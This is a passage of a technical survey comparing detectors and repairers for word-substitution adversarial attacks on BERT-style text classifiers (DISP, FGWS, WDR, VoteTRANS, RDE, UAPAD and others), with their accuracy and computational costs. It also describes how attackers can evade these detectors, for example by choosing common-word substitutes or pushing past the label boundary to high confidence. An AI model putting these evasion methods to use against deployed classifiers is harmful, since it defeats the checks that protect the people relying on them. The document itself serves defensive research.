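Zhou and colleagues estimate a vector because the repair does not have to recover the exact word. Any word with a similar meaning should lead the classifier to the right label. In one of their examples, DISP replaces a misspelt "original" with "imaginative", and the review stays positive.

For a text with $m$ flagged tokens, DISP adds one full discriminator pass and $m$ short estimator passes to the classifier's pass. On a 44-word news item with three flagged words, the discriminator processes 44 words, the estimator 15 and the classifier 44, which is about 2.3 times the computation of the classifier alone. A text without flagged words still needs twice the computation, because the discriminator has to check it. The nearest-neighbour search needs little computation by comparison. Zhou and colleagues arrange the vectors in a graph, so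 the search time grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

Memory is a bigger problem. The defence's two BERT-base networks take about 880 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The public fastText collection that Zhou and colleagues used has two million vectors of 300 numbers each, which adds 2.4 gigabytes, not counting the links of the graph. The defence would occupy more than seven times as much memory as the classifier it protects. An operator could save much of this by keeping only the vectors of common words.

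DISP was tested on IMDB and on SST-2, a dataset of short review sentences, with three kinds of misspelling and two kinds of word replacement. On SST-2, DISP raised BERT's average accuracy under these attacks from 63.5% to 80.8% without reducing its clean accuracy of 92.3%. Running a spell-checker before DISP raised accuracy under attack to 85.0%. On IMDB, DISP raised accuracy under attack from 85.7% to 93.1%, close to BERT's 94.3% on clean reviews.

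Those attacks were weak, however. For each text, the program tried 50 random alterations and kept one that changed the predicted label, if any did. These attacks left BERT's accuracy on IMDB at 85.7% before DISP's repairs, while TextFooler, which searches for the most damaging swaps, lowered it far more.

On IMDB, when the attack replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in vector space, DISP's discriminator found only 21% of the altered tokens, and about four in five of the tokens it flagged were unaltered. Yet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, nearly its level before the attack. Correct repairs can hardly explain that. Adversarial texts tend to lie just past the boundary between labels, so replacing other words may have been enough to push them back across it. If so, part of DISP's success on long reviews comes from disturbing the text, which doesn't require two extra networks.

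### FGWS: exchanging rare words for common ones

Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) needs no extra network. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often each word occurs in the training data and found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDB, the words that the PWWS attack removed had an average log frequency of 6.9, compared with 4.4 for the words it inserted. Since these are natural logs, the removed words were typically about 12 times as common.

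FGWS reverses the exchange. Let $\phi(x)$ be the log frequency of a word $x$ in the training data. Every word with $\phi(x) < \delta$ counts as rare. The program collects its synonyms from WordNet and its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors, and replaces it with the most frequent of these, provided that this candidate is more common than the original. The result is a second text, $X'$. If $y$ is the label that the classifier gives the incoming text $X$, and $f(X)_y$ is its confidence in that label, FGWS flags the text as adversarial when

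$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

In one example from the paper, a review describes "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the classifier's label to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. DISP missed "odoriferous" but changed "impertinent" to "little", which was enough to restore the positive label.

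FGWS queries the classifier twice per text, once with $X$ and once with $X'$, so $q = 2$ in the cost formula. A word's replacement does not depend on its neighbours, so a developer can compute all the replacements in advance and store them in a table. Apart from the second query, FGWS therefore adds almost no computation per text. A later timing test gives its speed in seconds. The classifier needs no retraining, and black-box access to its scores is enough.

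Setting the thresholds does require some attacked text. Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ by attacking the validation set with a simple method of their own choice, which replaces random words with whichever WordNet synonym shifts the classifier's confidence most. They set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. Against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the detector then gave these results, in percent:

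| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after FGWS | Accuracy after DISP | Attacks FGWS detected | False positive rate of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 76.4 | 9.3 |
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7 | 80.6 | 74.1 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 11.4 |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 11.4 |

FGWS, which uses a frequency table and a list of synonyms, restored accuracy at least as well as DISP, which uses two BERT networks. FGWS was clearly better at detecting adversarial texts on IMDB, but the two were level on SST-2 under the genetic attack. The best F1 score in the abstract, 91.4%, comes from the same simple attack that Mozes and colleagues used to choose $\delta$, so the scores on PWWS and the genetic attack are a fairer guide.

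The weaker detection on SST-2 fits the frequency data. The words PWWS removed from those short reviews were about seven times as common as their replacements, but only about twice as common when Mozes and colleagues excluded replacements that never occur in the training data. Much of the frequency difference therefore comes from words the classifier has never seen.

### Attacks that choose common words

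If no word in a text is rarer than $\delta$, FGWS leaves the text unchanged, so $X'$ equals $X$. The difference in confidence is then zero, and the detector can't flag the text at any setting of $\gamma$. FGWS can detect PWWS attacks because the thesaurus PWWS uses supplies rare words such as "odoriferous", while the words that BERT proposes for BAE tend to be common.

Mosca and colleagues ran FGWS against four attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These are its F1 scores:

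| Attack | IMDB | AG's News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 89.5 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| TextFooler | 86.0 | 87.0 | not run |
| IGA | 83.8 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| BAE | 65.6 | 55.8 | 29.4 |

On IMDB, FGWS detected 83% of the texts altered by the PWWS attack but only about half of those altered by BAE. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review snippets, it detected fewer than one in five BAE texts.

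An attacker who knows about FGWS could also restrict a thesaurus-based attack to substitutes as frequent as the words they replace. In a preliminary test by Mozes and colleagues, this made the attacks much less effective because they had fewer candidates to choose from, but the test left open whether FGWS could detect the ones that still succeeded. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) tested FGWS with a convolutional network on AG's News, against an attacker who could also query the detector. FGWS did poorly, and the paper suggests that the attacker avoided low-frequency words.

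### Lookup tables and learned repairers

A lookup gives a word the same replacement in every sentence. DISP and the spelling recogniser run a network on each text and can use the surrounding words, which can help when an edit produces another real word. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' test edits changes "moviemaking at its best" to "moviemaking at its beast". "Beast" is an ordinary English word, so a lookup table has no basis for replacing it, but a network that also processes "moviemaking at its" might detect the edit.

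Using context this way adds computation to every text, because the repairer has to run before anyone knows whether the text needs repair. In a service where one text in a thousand is adversarial, DISP would run its discriminator on 999 clean texts for each attack. The small spelling recogniser wastes far less computation on clean texts.

A learned repairer is also a network that an attacker can try to fool. Its output can change when a neighbouring word changes, so there are too many possible outputs to list for a long text. With a fixed table, a developer can list each word's possible replacements in advance. Jones and colleagues used this kind of enumeration to compute worst-case accuracy for RobEn.

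The methods also differ in upkeep. A developer can add a new product name to a table in seconds, though FGWS also needs a frequency count for it. A learned repairer may need retraining when the language or the attacks change, but it can carry over to related text. DISP trained on long IMDB reviews gave 80.1% accuracy under attack on SST-2, compared with 80.8% when trained on SST-2 itself.

### EDIT: repair with an alert for a human analyst

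Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) later combined several of these ideas in a system that calls in a person when the repair fails. They introduced it in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*. The system is called EDIT (also known as Alert-ME) in a revised version of the paper with new experiments.

EDIT begins with a detector that uses word frequencies, along with attention weights and gradients, which indicate how much each word contributes to the classifier's output. A small decision-tree model, trained on about 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial texts, uses statistics of these values to classify each text as clean or adversarial. Only flagged texts go on to the repair step.

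For those, another small model picks out the suspicious words. Among other features, it uses the change in the classifier's confidence when EDIT masks each word in turn. EDIT then collects up to ten replacements per suspicious word from each of WordNet, GloVe vectors and BERT. It gives priority to replacements that lower confidence in the current label, keep the meaning and occur often in the training data. The repair is complete when the label has changed and the detector no longer flags the text. If that never happens, EDIT sends a security analyst an alert with a log of what it tried.

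In the comparison with other detectors, EDIT's detector had an F1 between 86% and 95% across four datasets and two classifiers, with false positive rates from 8% to 17.5%. After repair, a median of 88.6% of the flagged texts received the true label. Repair worked best on DeepWordBug's misspellings, at 95.9%, and worst on BAE's replacements, at 85.0%. The whole system scored 89% on average, but this measure counts a wrong label as a success if the system also raises an alert. Without the alerts, the average is 84%.

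Feature extraction for detection takes 0.05 to 0.15 seconds per text on a T4, an older data-centre graphics card. Repair is slower, averaging 6.6 to 16.5 seconds per text on IMDB with BERT and 8.8 to 26.4 seconds with RoBERTa, depending on the attack.

Judging by the number of forward passes, most of the time probably goes to trying replacements. The median IMDB review in the test has 161 words, so masking each word in turn takes 161 passes. On IMDB with BERT, the model that picks out suspicious words wrongly marked 26% of the unaltered words, or about 42 in a review of that length. With up to 30 replacements for each, the program might try more than 1,200 altered texts, though it can stop as soon as one works.

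EDIT is a cascade, so most clean texts should skip the repair step. But with BERT on IMDB, it wrongly flags 13% of clean reviews and sends them to repair. If each repair took 6.6 seconds, the lowest measured time, repair would add an average of almost 0.9 seconds per clean review, about six times as long as detection takes.

### What a wrong repair does to clean text

Pruthi and colleagues found that the neutral back-off clearly hurt accuracy when they moved from film reviews to judging whether two sentences mean the same. BERT's accuracy on 200 clean pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names. Two sentences about different companies can look like paraphrases once both names have become "a". Pass-through left clean accuracy at 89.0% and scored 81.5% with two edits, against 82.5% for the neutral word. A difference of one point on 200 pairs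 is too small to mean much, so on this task the neutral word led to ten fewer correct answers on clean pairs and added almost no protection.

A repair can also do harm when the repairer correctly identifies the altered word. In the review "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP found the misspelling but replaced it with "that", which removed the only word that expressed a feeling, and the classifier labelled the review positive. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of poor replacements by restoring the original word wherever DISP's discriminator flagged one. Accuracy under attack on SST-2 rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. The remaining 8-point gap to the clean accuracy of 92.3% arose mostly because the discriminator had missed altered words or flagged the wrong ones.

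A bad synonym from FGWS does limited harm if the operator uses the repaired text only for comparison. It may cause a false alarm, but if the text passes, its label still comes from the original wording. When Mozes and colleagues had the classifiers label the rewritten clean texts instead, accuracy changed little on IMDB but fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points on SST-2, where each word contributes more to the meaning.

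With EDIT, only 69% of the clean texts that the detector wrongly flagged were classified correctly after repair. At false positive rates of 8% to 17.5%, roughly 2 to 5 of every 100 clean texts would have the wrong label after an unnecessary repair. An analyst could correct some of them, but only where the system had raised an alert.

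## Testing the effect of every word: the detector of Mosca et al. and voting methods

FGWS misses attacks that use common words because it relies only on how rare a word is. But any successful substitution has to change the classifier's output, and a detector can measure that effect directly. Mosca and colleagues do this by removing one word at a time and rerunning the classifier on each incomplete copy. Other detectors replace words with synonyms and compare the copies' labels with the input's label. None of these methods needs access to the classifier's internals. The computation they require depends almost entirely on the number of copies, which ranges from 25 to about 2,000 for a long review.

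### Word-level Differential Reaction

For each class, a classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. Let $y^*$ be the label that the classifier $f$ gives to a text $x$. To measure the effect of the word $x_i$, the detector replaces it with an "unknown" token and runs the classifier on the result, written $x \setminus x_i$. The Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR) is the logit of the label $y^*$ minus the highest logit of any other class:

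$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i, f) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

A positive score means that the classifier gives the same label without the word. A negative score means that the label changes.

The paper's example is a review that calls a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". The attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", which changed the label from negative to positive. These are the logits for the altered review:

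| Word removed | Logit, positive | Logit, negative | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.17 | −1.85 | 4.02 |
| tough | −1.50 | 2.14 | −3.64 |
| silly | −1.37 | 1.38 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| realized | 1.36 | −1.07 | 2.43 |

The classifier had labelled the altered review positive, so the score for "tough" is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. Removing that word restores the original label, changing the classifier's output from 98% positive to 97% negative. Removing a word from the unaltered review has a much smaller effect. Even without "worst", its most important word, the score falls only from 6.89 to 3.43, and the label stays negative.

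Removing "absolutely", a word the attack didn't change, lowers the altered review's score from 4.02 to 0.79. Removing it from the unaltered review changes the score by only 0.03. An altered text usually lies close to the boundary between two labels, so removing even a word that the attack didn't change can have a large effect on the score.

The detector sorts the scores of all the words in a text and pads the list with zeros to a fixed length. It passes the list to XGBoost, a classifier that combines small decision trees, in this case 29 with a depth of at most three. Mosca and colleagues also tried five other kinds of classifier on the same lists. The choice made little difference, with F1 ranging from 90.4 to 92.4.

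The list contains only the sizes of the words' effects, and its format doesn't depend on the number of classes, so a detector trained on one task can run on another. The detector can also use probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A rented classifier is therefore sufficient if it returns probabilities with enough decimal places.

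### Long reviews and short ones

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 film reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT. On new IMDB reviews with the same attack, it reached an F1 of 92.1, averaged over 30 random splits of the data. They then tested it on other datasets, attacks and classifiers without retraining. These are its F1 scores with DistilBERT as the protected model:

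| Attack | IMDB | AG's News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 92.1 | 93.1 | 74.1 |
| TextFooler | 94.2 | not run | not run |
| IGA | 88.5 | not run | 70.4 |
| BAE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 68.5 |

A second version, trained on 2,400 news items, scored 91.4 on IMDB reviews altered by PWWS. That is less than a point below the version trained on reviews, even though the news items have four possible labels and the reviews have two.

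By the paper's count, WDR beat FGWS in 22 of 28 settings and lost in five, with an average lead of 9.0 points. All five losses were on the PWWS attack, which substitutes rare thesaurus words that FGWS detects well. The six settings with the BAE attack account for almost three quarters of the total lead, and the average lead in the other 22 is only 3.2 points. So WDR mostly improves on FGWS against attacks that choose common words.

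On Rotten Tomatoes, where the snippets average about 19 words, F1 fell to between 68 and 76 across the two versions of the detector. Mosca and colleagues explain that a text this short may contain only a few words that matter for the label, so an ordinary word can affect the label as much as a substituted one. For example, removing "dull" from "a dull film" would probably change the label even though nobody has tampered with the text.

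The detector still caught 75% to 90% of the attacks on these snippets, so false alarms must account for much of the drop. The paper doesn't report the false positive rate directly, but F1 and recall determine it on a balanced test set. By this calculation, the detector trained on reviews flagged roughly 36% of clean snippets in the PWWS test and 47% in the IGA test, which is too many for it to be of much practical use.

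On long reviews, an operator can adjust the trade-off with the threshold. These are the percentages for IMDB and PWWS:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.6 | 85.9 |
| 0.15 | 98.4 | 82.3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 catches another 1.2% of attacks and flags another 2.0% of clean texts. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.15 catches only another 0.8% of attacks and flags another 3.6% of clean texts.

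The false positive rate may be higher in actual use than these figures suggest. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test paired original texts with their altered versions and left out originals that the classifier mislabels without any attack. Many of those originals probably lie close to the boundary between labels, where removing one word is most likely to change the result.

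A more recent test by Zhu and colleagues confirms the results on longer texts. They ran WDR with a BERT classifier on IMDB, AG's News and Yelp restaurant reviews, against four word-substitution attacks. With 10% of clean texts wrongly flagged, WDR caught 91.4% to 100% of the attacks. The benchmark they used comes from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and also includes SST-2, whose sentences have a median length of 16 words. Zhu and colleagues left SST-2 out, so their test doesn't show whether WDR still has trouble with short reviews.

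### One pass for every word

WDR runs $n + 1$ forward passes on a text of $n$ words, so it needs 45 for a 44-word news item and 162 for a 161-word review. The review is less than four times as long as the news item, but testing it takes about 13 times as much computation because it needs more passes and each pass processes more words.

The decision trees add almost no computation. Each of the 29 trees makes at most three comparisons, or 87 in total, while a single BERT pass takes billions of arithmetic operations.

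Training the detector requires the same word-by-word passes. At the median length, computing the scores for 3,000 reviews takes about 486,000 passes, plus those needed to generate the attacks. Using the detector on a new task without retraining it avoids this computation.

Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are "relatively expensive to compute". They write that this did not limit their own experiments but could be a drawback with particularly long texts.

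Running the copies as one batch shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the computation. On short news items, Zhu and colleagues measured a total running time about 43 times that of the classifier alone, close to the 45 passes in the formula. Batching also doesn't lower the bill if an outside service charges for each text.

Testing fewer words would reduce the computation. Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, and found that the first three scores in the sorted list influence the detector most. They suggest that replacing two or three words is enough to change the label of most texts, so the other scores carry little information.

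However, the detector has to compute all the scores before it can rank them. To save passes, it needs another way to choose which words to test, such as the gradients that white-box detectors use. It could also choose words at random, though a partial test may not be enough.

In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) test only a fraction of the words. Their detector, MLMD, masks one selected word per copy, has a language model such as BERT fill the gap, and classifies the completed copy. A text of $n$ words produces $rn$ copies, where $r$ is the masking rate. Each copy needs one pass through the language model and one through the classifier. At a masking rate of 30%, a 161-word review would therefore take about 97 passes instead of 162.

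Zhang and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2, and say that performance changes little with the masking rate. This suggests that a detector doesn't have to test every word. But filling in the mask doubles the number of passes per copy, so MLMD needs fewer passes than WDR only when the masking rate is below about one half.

### Voting over random copies

A detector can also use a fixed number of altered copies, whatever the length of the text. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* describes a detector, RS&V, that makes 25 copies and changes many words at once in each. It is based on the assumption that the substituted words in an attack work only in combination, so changing enough of them at random should make the attack fail.

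A preliminary experiment supports this idea. When 40% of the words in AG's News items were replaced at random with an "unknown" token, a convolutional network still labelled more than 90% of the clean items correctly, and about half of the adversarial items regained their correct label. Random synonyms worked better than unknown tokens because they preserved more of the meaning.

RS&V makes each copy as follows:

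1. It sets aside the most frequent words in the training data, such as "the", because replacing them doesn't help and lowers accuracy on clean text.
2. It picks a share of the words at random from the rest, equal to 80% of the text's length for IMDB and 60% for the shorter datasets.
3. It replaces each of them with a random synonym from WordNet or from counter-fitted word vectors.

The protected model then classifies the 25 copies, and the detector adds up their logits for each class. If the class with the highest total differs from the label the model gave the original text, RS&V flags the text as adversarial and returns that class instead, which can correct the model's error. RS&V needs no training on adversarial examples.

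Many of the copies are poor English. One copy of an AG's News item about a browser flaw that "puts users at risk" reads "blue users at risk". The vote still produced the correct label, science and technology, with 93.6% confidence. DISP and FGWS also restored that label, but with 56.6% and 61.5% confidence. All three methods found the correct label without recovering the original wording that the attacker had removed.

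These are the averages over five synonym attacks on BERT, in percent:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean text, without and with RS&V | Accuracy under attack, without and with RS&V | F1 of RS&V | F1 of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.9 / 92.1 | 14.6 / 88.7 | 96.5 | 91.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7 / 75.8 | 15.5 / 69.5 | 93.0 | 88.8 |

RS&V almost eliminates the attacks' damage on IMDB and lowers clean accuracy by at most about a point. But BAE was not among the five attacks tested. RS&V draws its synonyms from the same sources as PWWS and TextFooler, so some of its random swaps may restore the original word. That is less likely with BAE, which uses BERT to propose substitutes.

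With 25 copies, RS&V takes 26 passes for any text. That is fewer than WDR needs for a 44-word news item and less than a sixth of what it needs for a 161-word review. For texts under 25 words, WDR needs fewer passes. In a test on AG's News, the results stabilized at about ten copies, which suggests that 11 passes could be enough.

Copies can also be shorter than the original. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, classify several random samples of a text, drawn as either single words or whole sentences, and take the majority label. Ten samples that each contain 30% of a text require about as much computation as classifying the full text three times, or somewhat less. The method outputs a label but doesn't flag the text as adversarial.

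### Several replacements for every word

CheckHARD, a detector by Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, goes through a text word by word like WDR, but tries several replacements for each word. It takes these from an existing attack program, such as PWWS, which uses WordNet synonyms. It flags the text if, for any word, the share of replacements that change the protected model's label exceeds a threshold. It uses only the labels, so the model doesn't have to return scores.

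In their example, PWWS turned "A warm, funny, engaging film" into "A warm, laughable, charter film", which a convolutional network labelled negative. Replacing "charter" with "engage" or "engaging" changes the label back to positive, while replacing "film" makes no difference. An analyst can therefore see which word caused the alarm. On IMDB, the word CheckHARD ranked most suspicious had been altered in 79% of attacked reviews, compared with 2% for FGWS.

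*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the decision. For each word, the detector takes a majority vote over the labels the classifier gives the text when that word is replaced. It flags the text if the vote disagrees with the original label or ends in a tie. It has no threshold to tune and stops at the first suspicious word. Both detectors can also use labels from other classifiers trained for the same task, which the papers call support models.

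The table compares the F1 scores of VoteTRANS and WDR with DistilBERT as the protected model. VoteTRANS used RoBERTa as its supporting model. One version took its replacements from the same program as the attacker, and the other always used PWWS.

| Dataset and attack | WDR | VoteTRANS, same program | VoteTRANS, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| IMDB, BAE | 88.0 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
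| AG's News, BAE | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | 70.4 | 86.9 | 80.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5 | 79.1 | 65.5 |

An operator rarely knows which program an attacker will use, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, VoteTRANS clearly beats WDR on long reviews but no longer leads on short ones attacked with BAE. The WDR figures come from the version trained on film reviews. The version trained on news scored 86.4 against BAE on AG's News, slightly better than either form of VoteTRANS.

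Some clean texts look adversarial to any detector of this kind. Nguyen-Son and colleagues describe a review snippet about children being occupied for 72 minutes. DistilBERT correctly labelled it negative, but 29 of 39 single-word replacements changed the label to positive. After an attack altered the snippet, only one of 42 replacements changed the new label, so VoteTRANS failed to detect the attack. Originals whose labels changed this easily accounted for 41% of the errors that Nguyen-Son and colleagues examined.

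The number of predictions grows with the number of words, replacements per word and models. In the VoteTRANS test, an average AG's News item had 42.6 words with 10.7 replacements each, so testing every replacement with two models would take about 911 predictions. The same calculation gives 5,166 for IMDB. VoteTRANS avoided more than three quarters of these predictions by rejecting unsuitable replacements and stopping early. It averaged 216 for AG's News and 1,151 for IMDB.

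Those averages underestimate what a real service would need, because half of the test texts were adversarial and VoteTRANS can stop early only when it finds something suspicious. With a small convolutional network as the protected model and RoBERTa as the supporting model, it took 0.37 seconds on an adversarial IMDB review and 17.5 seconds on a clean one. If the number of predictions is proportional to the time, a clean review requires about 2,250 predictions. Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of their main comparison because it would have taken too much computation.

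VoteTRANS can restrict the search to the words that most affect the label. The paper reports 32 predictions per text and an F1 score of 93.9 on AG's News, using the top 12% of words, and 61 predictions and an F1 score of 94.7 on IMDB, using the top 5%. These counts appear to leave out the ranking of the words. PWWS ranks words by replacing each one with an unknown token, as WDR does, which takes about 43 passes for a news item and 242 for a review. Adding these passes brings the totals to about 75 and 303, more than WDR needs.

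CheckHARD picks its subset at random, so it needs no ranking. With 3% of the words in each IMDB review, it ran 39 times faster but still had an F1 of 85.7. On a balanced test set, that score requires catching at least 75% of the attacks. Yet more than a third of the attacked reviews had only one altered word, and a random 3% of the words would include it 3% of the time.

CheckHARD must therefore have caught most of those attacks without testing the altered word, most likely because of its support model, RoBERTa. The attacks targeted a convolutional network. RoBERTa is a much stronger classifier and probably still labelled most of the altered reviews correctly, so its labels disagreed with the network's whichever word CheckHARD replaced. If so, an operator could catch many of the same attacks with two passes, by running each model once on the text as received and comparing the labels.

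Using RoBERTa as the classifier may be simpler still. On SST-2, CheckHARD with RoBERTa raised the convolutional network's accuracy on clean text from 81.9% to 88.3%, but RoBERTa alone scored 95.3%. Without a support model, CheckHARD's F1 against PWWS was 77.2 even when it used the attacker's own program, barely above FGWS's 76.3. With other programs, CheckHARD's F1 was between 67 and 73.

VoteTRANS depends less on the second model, at least on longer texts. Without that model, its F1 against PWWS on AG's News was 95.2, compared with 91.1 for WDR. When the replacements came from a different program, its F1 was usually between 88 and 95, but it fell to 41 with Checklist.

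### Attackers who know about the detector

WDR removes one word at a time, so an attacker might evade it by altering enough extra words that no single removal restores the original label. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested something close to this by running PWWS until the classifier assigned high confidence to the wrong label. On AG's News, with confidence of at least 90%, WDR's F1 fell to 25.0 while VoteTRANS scored 79.2. Only 19 adversarial texts reached that level, so the exact figures are unreliable. On IMDB, VoteTRANS's lead over WDR widened from 4.2 to 18.4 points as the required confidence rose.

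They also tested an attacker who has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Against an undefended convolutional network, PWWS succeeded on 88.8% of AG's News texts and every IMDB review. WDR reduced these success rates to 5.2% and 16.4%, and VoteTRANS reduced them to 0.4% and 4.3%. This is good evidence that the detectors work against an attacker who reruns a standard program, but weaker evidence that they work against one who changes the search itself, for example by aiming for high confidence from the start.

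Short texts were again harder to defend. When PWWS attacked a convolutional network on SST-2, accuracy fell to 37.0% with CheckHARD as the defense and to 15.2% with FGWS.

With RS&V, a convolutional network kept between 81.4% and 89.4% accuracy on AG's News under five attacks that could query the detector, about the same as when the attackers didn't know about it. The paper suggests that randomness makes good substitutions harder to find, since RS&V generates different copies of the same text each time. As with Random Substitution Encoding, an attacker could average out that randomness over repeated queries, but the test did not include this.

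## Detectors that read gradients and hidden states

WDR and the voting detectors use only the classifier's outputs, so they must rerun it for every word or copy they test. An operator who hosts the classifier can get much of the same information with fewer runs. During an ordinary forward pass, BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers that represents the whole text, and a detector can check whether this vector resembles those of normal texts. The operator can also run a backward pass to get the gradients for all words at once.

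Let $L$ be the loss, a number that is low when the model is confident in its label, and let $e_t$ be the vector that represents word $t$ at the model's input. If each vector changes by a small amount $\Delta_t$, the loss changes by about

$$\sum_t \nabla_{e_t} L \cdot \Delta_t$$

One forward and one backward pass produce every gradient in this sum, however long the text is. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it also produces gradients for the model's weights. A detector needs only the gradients for the input, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. For a 161-word review, the total is equivalent to about two forward passes, compared with 162 for WDR.

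However, gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and masking a word is a large change. Some detectors therefore use gradients only to pick the words most worth testing, then mask those words and run the classifier again.

### Density of the hidden features: MLE and RDE

The simplest white-box detectors need no gradients. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* describes two that use the vector $z$ from the classifier's last layer. For each class $k$, the detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of the classifier's own training texts, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$:

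$$p(z \mid k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)\right)$$

A density-based detector flags a text whose vector has a low density, meaning it lies far from the vectors of normal texts. The version called MLE (maximum likelihood estimation) uses the plain average and covariance of the training vectors. The idea comes from image recognition.

MLE can be unreliable with this many dimensions. A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and in some directions the training vectors hardly vary. Yoo and colleagues measured variances as small as $10^{-12}$. The formula divides by these variances, so a meaningless deviation in such a direction can dominate the result. A few unusual training texts can also pull the average away from where most texts lie.

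Robust density estimation (RDE) deals with both problems. It first uses kernel principal component analysis to reduce each vector to the 100 dimensions that explain most of the variation, which leaves 5,050 covariance entries to estimate. It then searches for the most tightly packed subset of the training vectors, a little over half of them by default, and fits the Gaussian to that subset alone.

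Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds and requires no adversarial examples. At run time, RDE uses the forward pass that the classifier makes anyway. It also compares the new vector with the stored training vectors. With 4,000 stored vectors, for instance, this takes about three million multiplications and 12 megabytes of memory, while BERT's own pass takes billions of operations.

These are the percentages of attacks on BERT that each detector caught with a false positive rate of 10%:

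| Dataset and attack | FGWS | MLE | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 84.6 | 86.3 | 96.6 |
| IMDB, BAE | 62.1 | 81.8 | 93.8 |
| AG's News, PWWS | 91.0 | 70.4 | 88.7 |
| AG's News, BAE | 64.3 | 72.7 | 96.6 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 79.9 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| SST-2, BAE | 34.7 | 32.6 | 48.0 |

RDE does not depend on rare words, so on longer texts it detects BAE attacks, which substitute common words, almost as well as it detects the other attacks. But FGWS detects more PWWS attacks than RDE does, by about 2 points on AG's News and 26 points on SST-2. RDE misses about half of the attacks on SST-2, where the sentences are short.

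Yoo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works. A normal attack stops as soon as the label changes, but this one kept altering the text until the classifier was more confident in the wrong label. RDE's AUC on IMDB fell from 97.7 to 94.7 for BERT under TextFooler, and from 97.2 to 92.0 for RoBERTa under PWWS. FGWS did slightly better than it had against the normal attack, probably because the extra substitutions added more rare words for it to detect. The stronger attack is not much harder to run, as the average number of queries rose from 625 to 786 with TextFooler against RoBERTa.

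Five small training steps on 80 previously caught adversarial texts brought RDE's AUC for RoBERTa under PWWS back up to 94.5, but they alter the classifier. An attacker with full access to the model can also optimise the text directly against RDE's density score. An attack that approximated this produced texts that evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

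### One disturbance for every text: UAPAD

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* that detectors such as RDE need the classifier's training data, which a company may not release with its model. Their detector, UAPAD, instead uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single vector $\delta$ that changes the labels of most texts when added to their input vectors.

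To compute $\delta$, the developer starts with texts from an unrelated dataset and adjusts their input vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each one. Gradient steps then look for the $\delta$ of a fixed length that most increases the loss over all of them. This happens once, before the detector goes into service. For each incoming text $x$, the classifier then makes two forward passes, and UAPAD flags the text if

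$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\,\delta)$$

The factor $w$, which Gao, Dou and colleagues set to 0.5, weakens the disturbance so that most clean texts keep their label while the labels of most adversarial texts change.

UAPAD reportedly adds only 5% to 6% to classification time. Classifying 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.42 seconds without the detector and 3.58 with it. For IMDB reviews, the times were 4.33 and 4.61 seconds. The increase is small because both passes run in parallel, but the graphics card still does about twice the arithmetic.

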